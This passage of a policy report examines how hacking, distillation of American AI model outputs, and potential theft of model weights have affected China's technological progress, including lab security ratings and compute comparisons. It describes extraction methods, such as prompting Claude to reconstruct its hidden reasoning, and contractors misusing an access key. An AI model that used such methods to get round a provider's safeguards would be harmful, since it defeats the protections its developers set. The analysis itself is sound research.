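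China has done much better in the machines that etch circuits and deposit thin films than in lithography. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports strong sales by Chinese toolmakers in the first two fields but five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. The government supported all three fields, and foreign-trained engineers helped in each. Gerald Yin, for example, worked at the American firm Applied Materials before founding a Chinese maker of etching tools in 2004, and the two companies settled a trade-secrets lawsuit in 2010. Lithography probably lagged because its optics come from a few suppliers with decades of tacit knowledge and because a machine is useless until all its parts work together.

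### The 2015 pledge as a test

Obama and Xi made a pledge against commercial hacking in September 2015. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), this was the first time a Chinese leader had accepted the American distinction between commercial and security hacking. If China's progress depended on a steady supply of hacked files and the pledge cut off that supply, its progress should have slowed.

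Hacking fell, at least in the activity FireEye could observe. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 suspected Chinese groups from early 2013 to mid-2016. FireEye found 262 intrusions, 182 of them in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries, according to The Diplomat (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90 percent over two years. Between the pledge and June 2016, 13 groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan.

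The pledge can't have caused the whole fall, because FireEye dated the start of the fall to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye suspected three causes: American prosecutors' charges against five army officers in May 2014, other investigators' exposure of more Chinese hacking, and Xi's efforts to bring the army's hackers under tighter control and crack down on officers who used state resources for their own ends. Some of the intrusions that stopped may therefore have been soldiers' private business, which might never have helped a national programme.

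The threat of American sanctions also seems to have mattered. According to the same Reuters report, carried by NDTV, the steepest drop came in the summer before the pledge, when Washington was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies, and China may have cut back to avoid them. But FireEye relied on its own customers and sensors, so China's hackers may only have become harder to detect.

Commercial hacking later increased again, though people disagreed about how much. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the satellite-navigation company Trimble, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Prosecutors said the theft from Trimble took place in the months just after the pledge, but didn't accuse the Chinese government of ordering it. A year later Rob Joyce of the NSA said China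 was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement.

In 2018 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute studied such agreements between China and the United States, Australia and Germany, and concluded that China was clearly or probably breaking all three. *Hacking for ca$h*, a summary in the institute's own publication, The Strategist, adds that the Ministry of State Security, which had taken over the work from the army, reportedly had much more careful hackers. James Lewis of CSIS disagreed that summer, telling Mitchell (2018), in *CSIS' Lewis*, that most people thought the agreement was holding. Lewis may have been judging by the army's behaviour, since he reportedly tied the agreement's failure to what the army did next.

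China's catch-up didn't visibly slow when its hacking eased in 2015 and 2016. In 2017 the C919 airliner first flew, the J-20 fighter entered service and CATL became the world's largest maker of electric-car batteries. But engineers would have designed those products several years earlier, when Chinese hacking was near its peak. If stolen files take five to ten years to affect a product, the effects of the lull should have appeared between 2020 and 2026. Hacking had resumed by then, and American export controls had tightened, so any slowdown would have several possible causes. The episode gives some reason to doubt that Chinese industry needed newly stolen files every year, but it can't show how much the older files had helped.

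### A central part of the system, or a minor input?

Those who see theft as central rarely claim that hacking alone explains China's catch-up. Hannas and Tatlow's *China's Quest for Foreign Technology* and ITIF both describe a national system in which theft, recruitment, investment and research support one another. There is good evidence for some of these links. ITIF reports that hackers working for the Hainan branch of the Ministry of State Security had help from university staff in recruiting both hackers and linguists who could interpret stolen material. The recruitment of linguists suggests that the stolen files were meant to be used, not just to impress superiors.

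Shedd goes further, telling Congress that Beijing's campaign to take Western commercial secrets "kicked into high gear" when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. But foreign investment and exports also surged then, so the date supports both explanations equally well. Brazil compares smuggling to a cocktail glass and talent programmes to a firehose, and says that adding willing foreign suppliers and hacking makes the flow seem like Niagara Falls. Because he adds suppliers and hacking together, his comparison doesn't separate their contributions either.

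Lindsay's doubts about absorption suggest that theft explains less of the catch-up, and the political scientists Menaldo and Wittstock add a historical argument. Continental Europeans spied on British factories during the Industrial Revolution, and Britain barred skilled machinists from emigrating. But Menaldo and Wittstock argue that from the mid-19th century, inventors who licensed their patents abroad did more to spread industry than spying did, because they or their employees travelled with the inventions and adapted them to local materials. South Korea and Taiwan also copied and spied early on, then paid for more licences as their products became more advanced.

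They conclude that most Western technology reaches China through royalties, imported machinery and foreign investment, and they call attempts to steal or extract it self-defeating. The first claim is probably right about volume. The second is too strong, since Sinovel got stolen software working in its turbines within months. Spending on licences also can't show how much theft contributed, because it doesn't include stolen designs. They also concede that China's infringements far exceed those of South Korea, Taiwan and their neighbours, mostly because China is so much larger.

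The two views conflict less than their advocates suggest. Stopping only the hacking would probably have delayed Chinese batteries, trains and solar panels very little, because their makers could buy or license most of the technology they needed. It might have delayed weapons more, since nobody would sell China a stealth fighter. Menaldo and Wittstock leave national security aside, so their argument doesn't cover the cases where China had the fewest alternatives to theft. Stopping every kind of unauthorised transfer, including secrets carried by former employees, would have delayed China more, especially in chips.

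### When one factory has the technology

Even a successful theft usually gives new technology to only a few organisations. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that national power depends less on who makes a breakthrough than on how widely companies adopt it. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he distinguishes diffusion capacity, the ability to spread new technology among companies, from innovation capacity, the ability to produce inventions that are new to the world. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) contends that people who judge China by its inventions overestimate its ability to turn them into growth. The Soviet Union, one of his historical examples, produced impressive science after the Second World War, but much of its economy never benefited.

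If a stolen process raises output per worker by 20 percent, but the only factory using it employs 1 percent of the industry's workers, the industry's output rises by about 0.2 percent. If factories with half of the workers adopt it, output rises by about 10 percent. Spreading the process that widely takes technicians, common standards, equipment suppliers and managers willing to change how they work, none of which a hacker can steal. Secrecy makes this harder. Potkin reports that Huawei keeps its chip teams isolated from one another, which protects the project but also stops engineers from learning from other teams.

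China's solar and battery industries show that it can spread manufacturing technology very quickly when many companies compete and share suppliers. Ding's argument is therefore more persuasive about the economy as a whole than about China's best industries. It also matters less for weapons, because an air force can benefit from a single factory that makes good stealth fighters, even if no other company in the country learns to make them.

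## What has copying the outputs of American AI models done for Chinese developers?

American AI companies sell answers from their models over the internet, so a rival can learn from a model without breaking into its owner's computers. The usual method is distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of another. American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on an enormous scale and in violation of the sellers' terms. The copying has probably saved those developers a good deal of time and money. But they had nearly caught up by January 2025, before most of the documented copying, and have since fallen somewhat further behind.

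Copying a model's outputs yields much less than stealing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief with the weights and enough suitable computers can run the original model with all its abilities, including those a copier never thought to ask about. The copier has only questions and answers, and must train another model on them. That takes engineers, computing power and a model already good enough to learn from the answers. But the answers are easier to use than stolen aircraft drawings, because they are already text, which is what language models train on.

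A developer that copies a model's outputs also depends on the company selling access, which can close the developer's account or withhold its best model. Chinese engineers could study the F-35 files for years after the hackers had left, but a developer that wants to learn from next year's American model will need access to that model too.

### What the answers are for

Developers train a large model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text. In post-training, developers refine it by having it imitate good solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and by rewarding its successful attempts at problems (reinforcement learning). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four uses for another company's model in this process: making synthetic data, extracting reasoning, cleaning data and grading.

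A Chinese developer that wants its model to repair faulty software can ask an American model to write thousands of broken programs and fix them, then train its own model to imitate this synthetic data. It can also ask for the reasoning behind each repair, since the finished code shows what to change but not how to find the fault. Many American companies hide their models' reasoning to prevent this. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This reconstructed reasoning may not match how Claude reached the answer, but it can still be good training material.

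If the developer already has a million repairs from the internet, the American model can pick out the duplicates and mistakes. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most distillation is fairly harmless data processing. Many models can do this work, so losing access to one would often do a developer little harm.

Chinese developers can also use an American model to grade their own model's work instead of giving it examples to imitate. The Chinese model attempts a software repair, the American model scores the attempt, and training reinforces whatever scored well. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether a large piece of software still works after a rewrite takes a very capable model. A model trained this way can end up better than its grader, because the grader can recognize a good repair that it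 couldn't have made itself.

### What American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It added Alibaba in a June letter to two senators, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. By September it had attributed 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers between February and September, including Xiaomi and Zhipu.

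Lambert estimated that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. The last column below applies the average length from that estimate to each developer's exchanges. This is only a rough guide because some tasks need much longer answers than others.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged | Main skills sought | Tokens at Lambert's average |
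|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | 1.4 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer | 32 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding, tool use | 120 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba (May to July 2026) | 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | 1.4 to 3.8 trillion |

CNAS compares these volumes with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for the supervised fine-tuning of its reasoning model R1. A third of Lambert's total would be 8 to 21 times as much, which is less than the "orders of magnitude" CNAS claims. The three developers also took unequal shares. MiniMax's would be 19 to 51 times the size of the R1 dataset, while DeepSeek's would be smaller than that dataset.

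The American government went further than Anthropic in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government "likely" knew about it. That is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed it, and Beijing could have learned of the accusations from newspapers after February.

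Some of the advisory's dates can't be right. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following January. Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out in February 2025, a month after R1. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, all after the period the agencies give. The most likely explanation is that the agencies were counting later versions, since DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and V3 several times that year, and ended the period too early. If so, the list is evidence about DeepSeek's later models. Most of the American models on it could not have contributed to the original R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025.

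The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot copied. OpenAI gives away that model's weights under a licence that lets other developers build on it, so its inclusion isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the value of the copied data. Many people were misled, but DeepSeek's technical report on V3 explained that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

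The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to reporters in June or September. DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when reviewers for the journal Nature asked about R1. It said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though the model underlying R1 had trained on web pages, some of which contained answers from those models. That reply doesn't cover what DeepSeek may have done with Claude later.

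Others in Chinese AI have been more forthcoming. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts, and cites an interview in which a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation is widespread. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls, so it is not a neutral source. But it says it matched accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, which would be hard to explain innocently. There is better evidence that the copying took place than of what it achieved.

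### How much was it worth?

CNAS explains why nobody can measure the gain cleanly. That would require training the same Chinese model twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with the American answers and once without. Outsiders don't have the unfinished model or its other training data, and the copied answers are spread across several American companies. Training runs at today's scale also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The results might also soon be out of date, because developers keep finding new uses for the answers.

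Comparing finished models doesn't show how much copying helped either. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Developers could have produced this pattern by copying the skills that are easiest to copy, or by spending their limited money on skills that customers pay for.

CNAS nevertheless infers a large gain, because well-funded firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to make such an effort for nothing. Mandiant argued similarly about APT1, and the argument is better here because companies are spending their own money. But in 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for its mid-priced Claude model, so 400 billion tokens would cost only about $6 million. A developer might well pay that for a modest improvement, so the volume of copying doesn't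 show that the improvement was large.

Small experiments give a better idea of what copying does. In an early one, in 2023, researchers at Berkeley trained a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) on answers from ChatGPT, and it mostly learned to sound like ChatGPT. Raising the amount of training data from 25 million to 150 million tokens barely changed its scores in general knowledge, coding and mathematics.

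Distilling a reasoning model works much better. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's worked solutions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the results, including scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the source | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
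| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score at least a hundredfold on MATH, another mathematics test, and severalfold on GPQA. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 this way, so even DeepSeek's small share of the Claude exchanges could have been useful. The table also shows that smaller student models picked up less.

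These results probably overstate what a developer can get from Claude. DeepSeek owned the source model and could use all of its reasoning, while American companies try to hide their models' reasoning. Distilled models may also do well on the tests they trained for and worse elsewhere. Epoch AI guesses, without much confidence, that distillation can still reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold across a wider range of skills. It doubts that this would make up for the roughly tenfold difference in compute between the leading American companies and many of their rivals.

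An example with invented figures shows how such a saving could shorten the Chinese lag. Suppose American developers use four times as much compute for their best model each year, and a Chinese developer always has a quarter as much. If compute alone determined how good a model was, the Chinese developer would be a year behind. If distillation halved the compute it needed, it would be six months behind. Someone comparing the two countries' published results would see a six-month lag and could not tell that it would have been twelve months without distillation.

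The real saving may be smaller, because copied answers help with only part of the work. A developer at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils from other models, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that copied data is mostly a starting point and that the big improvements come from later reinforcement learning. Lambert agrees that the model must learn a great deal by trial and error. American models can help at this stage by grading its attempts, but the Chinese developer still has to build the practice problems and pay for the computing.

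The value of distillation also depends on what the developers would have done without it. The Zyphra developer thinks China has plenty of experts who could write equally good training data, and that companies copy mainly because models are cheaper and less trouble than people. CNAS, by contrast, takes the small size of China's industry for expert-written data as a sign of dependence on American models. But cheap copied answers would keep that industry small whether or not Chinese developers could do without them. If American companies cut off access completely, Chinese developers would probably lose some months building a replacement, and then pay more for their data.

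Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also treats copying as a substitute for missing data. It argues that independent companies have a greater need to copy than developers inside large technology groups, which have data from their other businesses. Yet Anthropic's largest accusation is against Alibaba, which has an enormous amount of such data, though its online shopping records may be of little use for teaching a model to write software.

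One developer's gains can spread quickly because many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and others can distil from those models without dealing with an American company. Unlike a stolen design kept within one institute, published weights give China a way around the slow diffusion that Ding describes, at least among AI developers.

### The case for Chinese engineering

Chinese developers have also invented ways to do more with less compute. Epoch AI singles out two from DeepSeek. Multi-head latent attention compresses what a model has to keep in memory about the text so far, which makes long answers cheaper to produce. Group relative policy optimisation simplifies reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average, so the developer doesn't need a second large model to estimate how good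 each answer should have been. DeepSeek published both methods, and a developer couldn't get either by asking Claude questions.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much compute as o1, the OpenAI model it rivalled, although its figure for o1 is speculative. R1's developers may have needed less partly because they knew that o1 worked. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of o1's release, and a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months. But Epoch AI doubts that companies with little compute make discoveries faster than companies with a lot, because testing new ideas also takes compute.

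The White House wrote in an April 2026 memorandum that models built by unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the original and only appear comparable on some tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. Moonshot's Kimi K3 complicates both views. The American agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, reports that K3 beat Fable at designing web pages and was among the best models at writing fast code for AI chips. Moonshot can't have got those results by imitating Fable's answers alone, so it must have added training, data or methods that worked better for those tasks.

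American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American companies building products on Chinese open models. The companies generally have permission, which matters for deciding who broke the rules but not for working out where a model's abilities came from.

The agencies' description of distillation as the core of Chinese development therefore seems too strong. A developer that only collected answers would have no model to train on them, and the six companies had to do their own pre-training and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's claim that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models is more plausible, at least for coding and tool use.

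### Has the lag shrunk?

Epoch AI estimates how long Chinese models take to match American ones, using an index that combines many capability tests. Since 2023 the average has been seven months, with a range of four to 14. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months. Seven to nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate for late 2026, but it covers only publicly tested models, and American companies may have better unreleased ones.

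The lag has not shrunk steadily as distillation grew. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, another Washington think tank, estimates from Epoch AI's chart that the best American model led by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. Kimi K3 later came within 5 points of Claude Fable 5.

Nearly all of the narrowing thus took place by January 2025, and the agencies date the campaigns from late 2024 at the earliest. Some earlier copying may have gone unnoticed. But Chinese companies started far behind in 2023 and had much published research to draw on, so they would have caught up quickly for a while even without copying. Most of the copying that Anthropic has counted took place in 2026, and it did not bring Chinese models as close to American ones as they had been in January 2025.

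By December the gap looked wide again on another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why have American models pulled ahead again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) reports a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, which ranked twelfth. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth before Artificial Analysis revised its tests in late October. The company added harder scientific and software tasks and more questions that it keeps private. Such questions are harder to train for, with or without copied answers. The drop suggests that the older tests had made Chinese models look closer than they were, but it doesn't show that those models suddenly fell behind.

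Qi admires Chinese engineering but thinks the gap is widening, because American companies have begun to block distillation, Chinese developers are short of compute, and American models now speed up the research that produces their successors. He cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When American models improve faster, the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in ability. A Chinese model seven months behind trails by seven points if American models gain one point a month, and by 14 points if they gain two. Chinese developers could therefore be improving faster than ever, with considerable help from the outputs of American models, and still fall further behind in ability.

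That makes the lag a poor measure of how much distillation helps. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own compute, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, and focus on distillation because it may matter a lot and looks fixable. If Chinese developers depend heavily on the outputs of American models, an American slowdown would leave them less to copy, and they would slow down too. If they mostly use those outputs to save money, they would keep going and catch up.

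## How much would stolen model weights help a state with less compute?

A state that stole an American model's weights, instead of copying its answers, would have the whole model on its own computers. It could probably start using the model within weeks, since a trained model doesn't have to be manufactured. But theft would not give the state any more compute (the computing power to train and run models), and China has far less of it than the United States. The stolen model would also fall behind as soon as its owner trained a better one. A single theft would therefore probably bring China almost level for a few months, though China could run far fewer copies of the model than its American owner could.

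### From a copied file to a working model

A fighter's design files and a model's weights differ at nearly every stage between the theft and the first use.

| Stage | Fighter design files | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to take | Thousands of folders, some incomplete or obsolete | A few very large files |
| Understanding it | Engineers must work out the reasons behind the design | Nobody has to understand the numbers to run the model |
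| Suppliers and tools | Special alloys, precise castings, new production lines | AI chips, electricity and software |
| Testing | Years of ground and flight tests | Days or weeks |
| Making more | Every aircraft needs its own parts and labour | Copying the file is nearly free, but each running copy occupies chips |
| Useful life | Decades, with upgrades | Perhaps a year at the frontier |

Tacit knowledge explains much of the difference. Nobody could write down how a model repairs faulty software, but training stores that skill in the weights. A thief could therefore use the copied weights directly, as with the files stolen from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), but still wouldn't learn how the developer trained the model.

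Model weights have already reached outsiders by other routes. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers. Within about a week, hobbyists were running a small version on laptops. Companies around the world, including many Chinese ones, now download and run much larger models whose developers publish the weights. Chinese developers therefore have plenty of practice at running other people's models and training them further for new purposes. But published weights come with instructions and suitable software. A thief who got only the weights of an American model might have to recreate some of that software.

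The chips are a bigger complication, because American developers write most of their software for chips that China can't freely buy, and Huawei's chips need different software. Blablová and Rahman (2025) reported in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that developers often found Huawei's software unstable and badly documented. Huawei was sending teams of engineers to help its big customers convert their programs. But programs that only run models are easier to convert than programs that train them, so several Chinese companies were already saving their Nvidia chips for training and using Huawei's for inference, which means running a trained model.

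Chinese developers seem to have become more confident in Huawei's chips since then. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). It intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train models on them. The timing depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. If that is true, Chinese chips should easily be able to run a stolen model of similar size.

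Suppose a stolen model has two trillion parameters of one byte each, so its weights fill two terabytes. A Huawei Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least 16 chips, and probably about 32, because the chips must also store the text the model is processing. Huawei has about 105,000 of these chips operating at its site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. At 32 chips per copy, they could run about 3,300 copies, each of which could handle many tasks at once.

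An intelligence agency searching for software flaws, or a laboratory working on one weapon, might never need more than a few thousand copies of a stolen model. In early December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. A stolen model that could repeat such a discovery would need to do so only once. Automating much of China's office work would take far more copies.

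### Greenblatt's argument

*DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that because stolen weights are easy to use, the quality of China's own models would matter much less if China stole the most important American ones. Greenblatt wrote it after DeepSeek's early releases had persuaded many people that China was closer to the United States than they had thought. The releases changed his view less because he already expected China to steal those American models.

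Greenblatt considered three levels of AI ability. At the lowest, AI systems multiply the labour going into AI research by ten. He expected security to be weak at this point, so a determined state could easily steal the model, though it might not yet see the theft as a top priority. At the second level, AI systems outperform the best human experts. He expected security to be better by then, but he also expected thieves to be more interested, and thought the model would probably be stolen. He expected security to hold only at the third level, when systems are very superhuman, partly because AI systems would have helped to improve it.

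Greenblatt names three things that determine which state is ahead when both have the same model: compute, adaptation time and utilisation. Adaptation time is how long the thief takes to get the stolen model working and fit it into its own research. Utilisation is how well an organisation uses the model once it works. He considers compute the most important, because AI systems can help with the other two but can't quickly produce a chip factory. He concludes that export controls should cover chips for inference as well as those for large training runs. He also expects that the United States would steal a Chinese company's weights if that company took the lead and kept them secret.

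On this view, DeepSeek's success still matters somewhat, because a country with skilled AI developers can adapt a stolen model faster, much as China's growing engineering skill made stolen aircraft data more useful. Greenblatt adds that a strong Chinese AI industry makes security look less worthwhile to American companies, though he thinks security is still worthwhile.

The argument depends on the state stealing weights at the right time, and probably more than once, because a state that steals one model and then loses access will soon have an outdated one. Greenblatt's predictions about security are his own judgments, not measurements, although what has since become known about American companies fits his expectation for the first level fairly well. A commenter on his post asked who would win a war if both sides had the same superhuman AI, but one had ten times the compute and the other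 had far more drones. Compute matters most in a contest over research or the economy, but in a war a state might do better with less compute and more weapons for the AI to control.

### How exposed are the weights?

The usual measure of how well a company protects its model weights is a set of five security levels from a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Each level describes the strongest attackers that the company could usually keep out.

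| Level | Attackers the company should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and many insiders |
| 4 | Most routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by those states |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither fully met even level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, since outsiders may miss defences that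 a company keeps secret.

In an August risk report that Faisal quotes, Anthropic conceded that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described the most sophisticated insiders and state attackers as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no other frontier developer met that standard either.

To improve security, Rosen said, companies would need to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. These measures could slow work on improving models, so companies that compete on speed have a reason to delay them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require companies to do more. Companies have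 made some effort. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that AI companies were recruiting from American intelligence agencies, including the CIA in OpenAI's case.

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. The closest recent incident at Anthropic was much less serious. In the spring of 2026, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use some of its models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the model.

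The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Edouard and Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI criticised a security official at an American AI company who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no similar model had appeared in China. They thought it strange to expect thieves to show off what they had stolen. A company selling access to a stolen model might reveal the theft, but an army or intelligence service could use one for years without publishing a test score. Public Chinese models trail American ones by several months, which suggests that nobody in China has released a stolen frontier model but is little evidence about secret use. Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might have very good models in private (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026).

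A state could also steal a model better than any on the market. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A state that stole such a model before its release would temporarily have better AI than the American public, though not better than the company that built it.

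### How much compute does China have?

The best-documented comparison is between individual data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that Horinger had computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted rooftop cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the computers could draw, then used Huawei's estimated sales to judge which chips were there. Horinger's estimated capacity is about 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

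The seven percent figure is based on one site, Horinger, so it doesn't show China's total compute as a share of America's. Horinger isn't China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another data centre in Inner Mongolia at 123,000 H100-equivalents. A country could also have a lot of compute spread across many modest sites. That would make it harder to train one huge model, because training works best when all the chips can exchange data quickly. It matters far less for inference, because copies of a stolen model can run in different cities without communicating.

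National totals are older and less certain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 machines, estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. It relied on public data, so it may omit secret machines. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American advantage at roughly tenfold, but its chart gives the United States 77 percent of total compute and China 12 percent, which is closer to six to one. In the spring of 2025, then, the United States probably had five to ten times as much compute as China.

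The gap in new chips is much wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's output of compute at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by the Hudson Institute, estimates that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026. China's installed compute is larger than these figures suggest because it includes many foreign chips. About a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024 alone, according to Blablová and Rahman, although most were versions weakened to comply with export rules. Unless China has imported many more since early 2025, its share of the world's compute has probably fallen.

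Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026, according to the estimates that Cottier and Bye used. Together these would match roughly 900,000 H100s on paper. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres alone have a capacity of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice as much.

These comparisons may slightly overstate the disadvantage of a state that only wants to run a stolen model. They mostly count how many calculations chips can do per second, but when a model generates an answer, the chips often spend more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. Huawei's 910C has 40 percent of the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200 (the speed at which a chip can read its own memory), but only a third of its calculating speed. Huawei's supply of fast memory should also improve. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable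 memory to narrow to a factor of 11 by 2028, even as Nvidia's chips do more calculation for each gigabyte. But it also estimates that smuggling in ten times as much memory as China can supply itself that year would raise Huawei's output to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

RAND argues that a country's total computing power matters more than whether it has the best single model. China can concentrate its chips on one important model and do well with it, but with fewer chips it can't run as many copies or try out as many new models. If AI systems can do the work of remote employees, the number of such workers a country has will depend on its supply of chips. RAND expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025, which they didn't quite do, but its argument would hold even if they had. A state that stole weights would gain a good model but no additional chips, which would leave it in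 much the position RAND described.

### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a follower is seven months behind the leader, roughly the current Chinese lag, and has a tenth of the leader's compute. It steals the leader's newest model once, then needs a month to get it running on its own chips. The leader keeps improving at a steady pace, and without the theft the follower would have stayed seven months behind.

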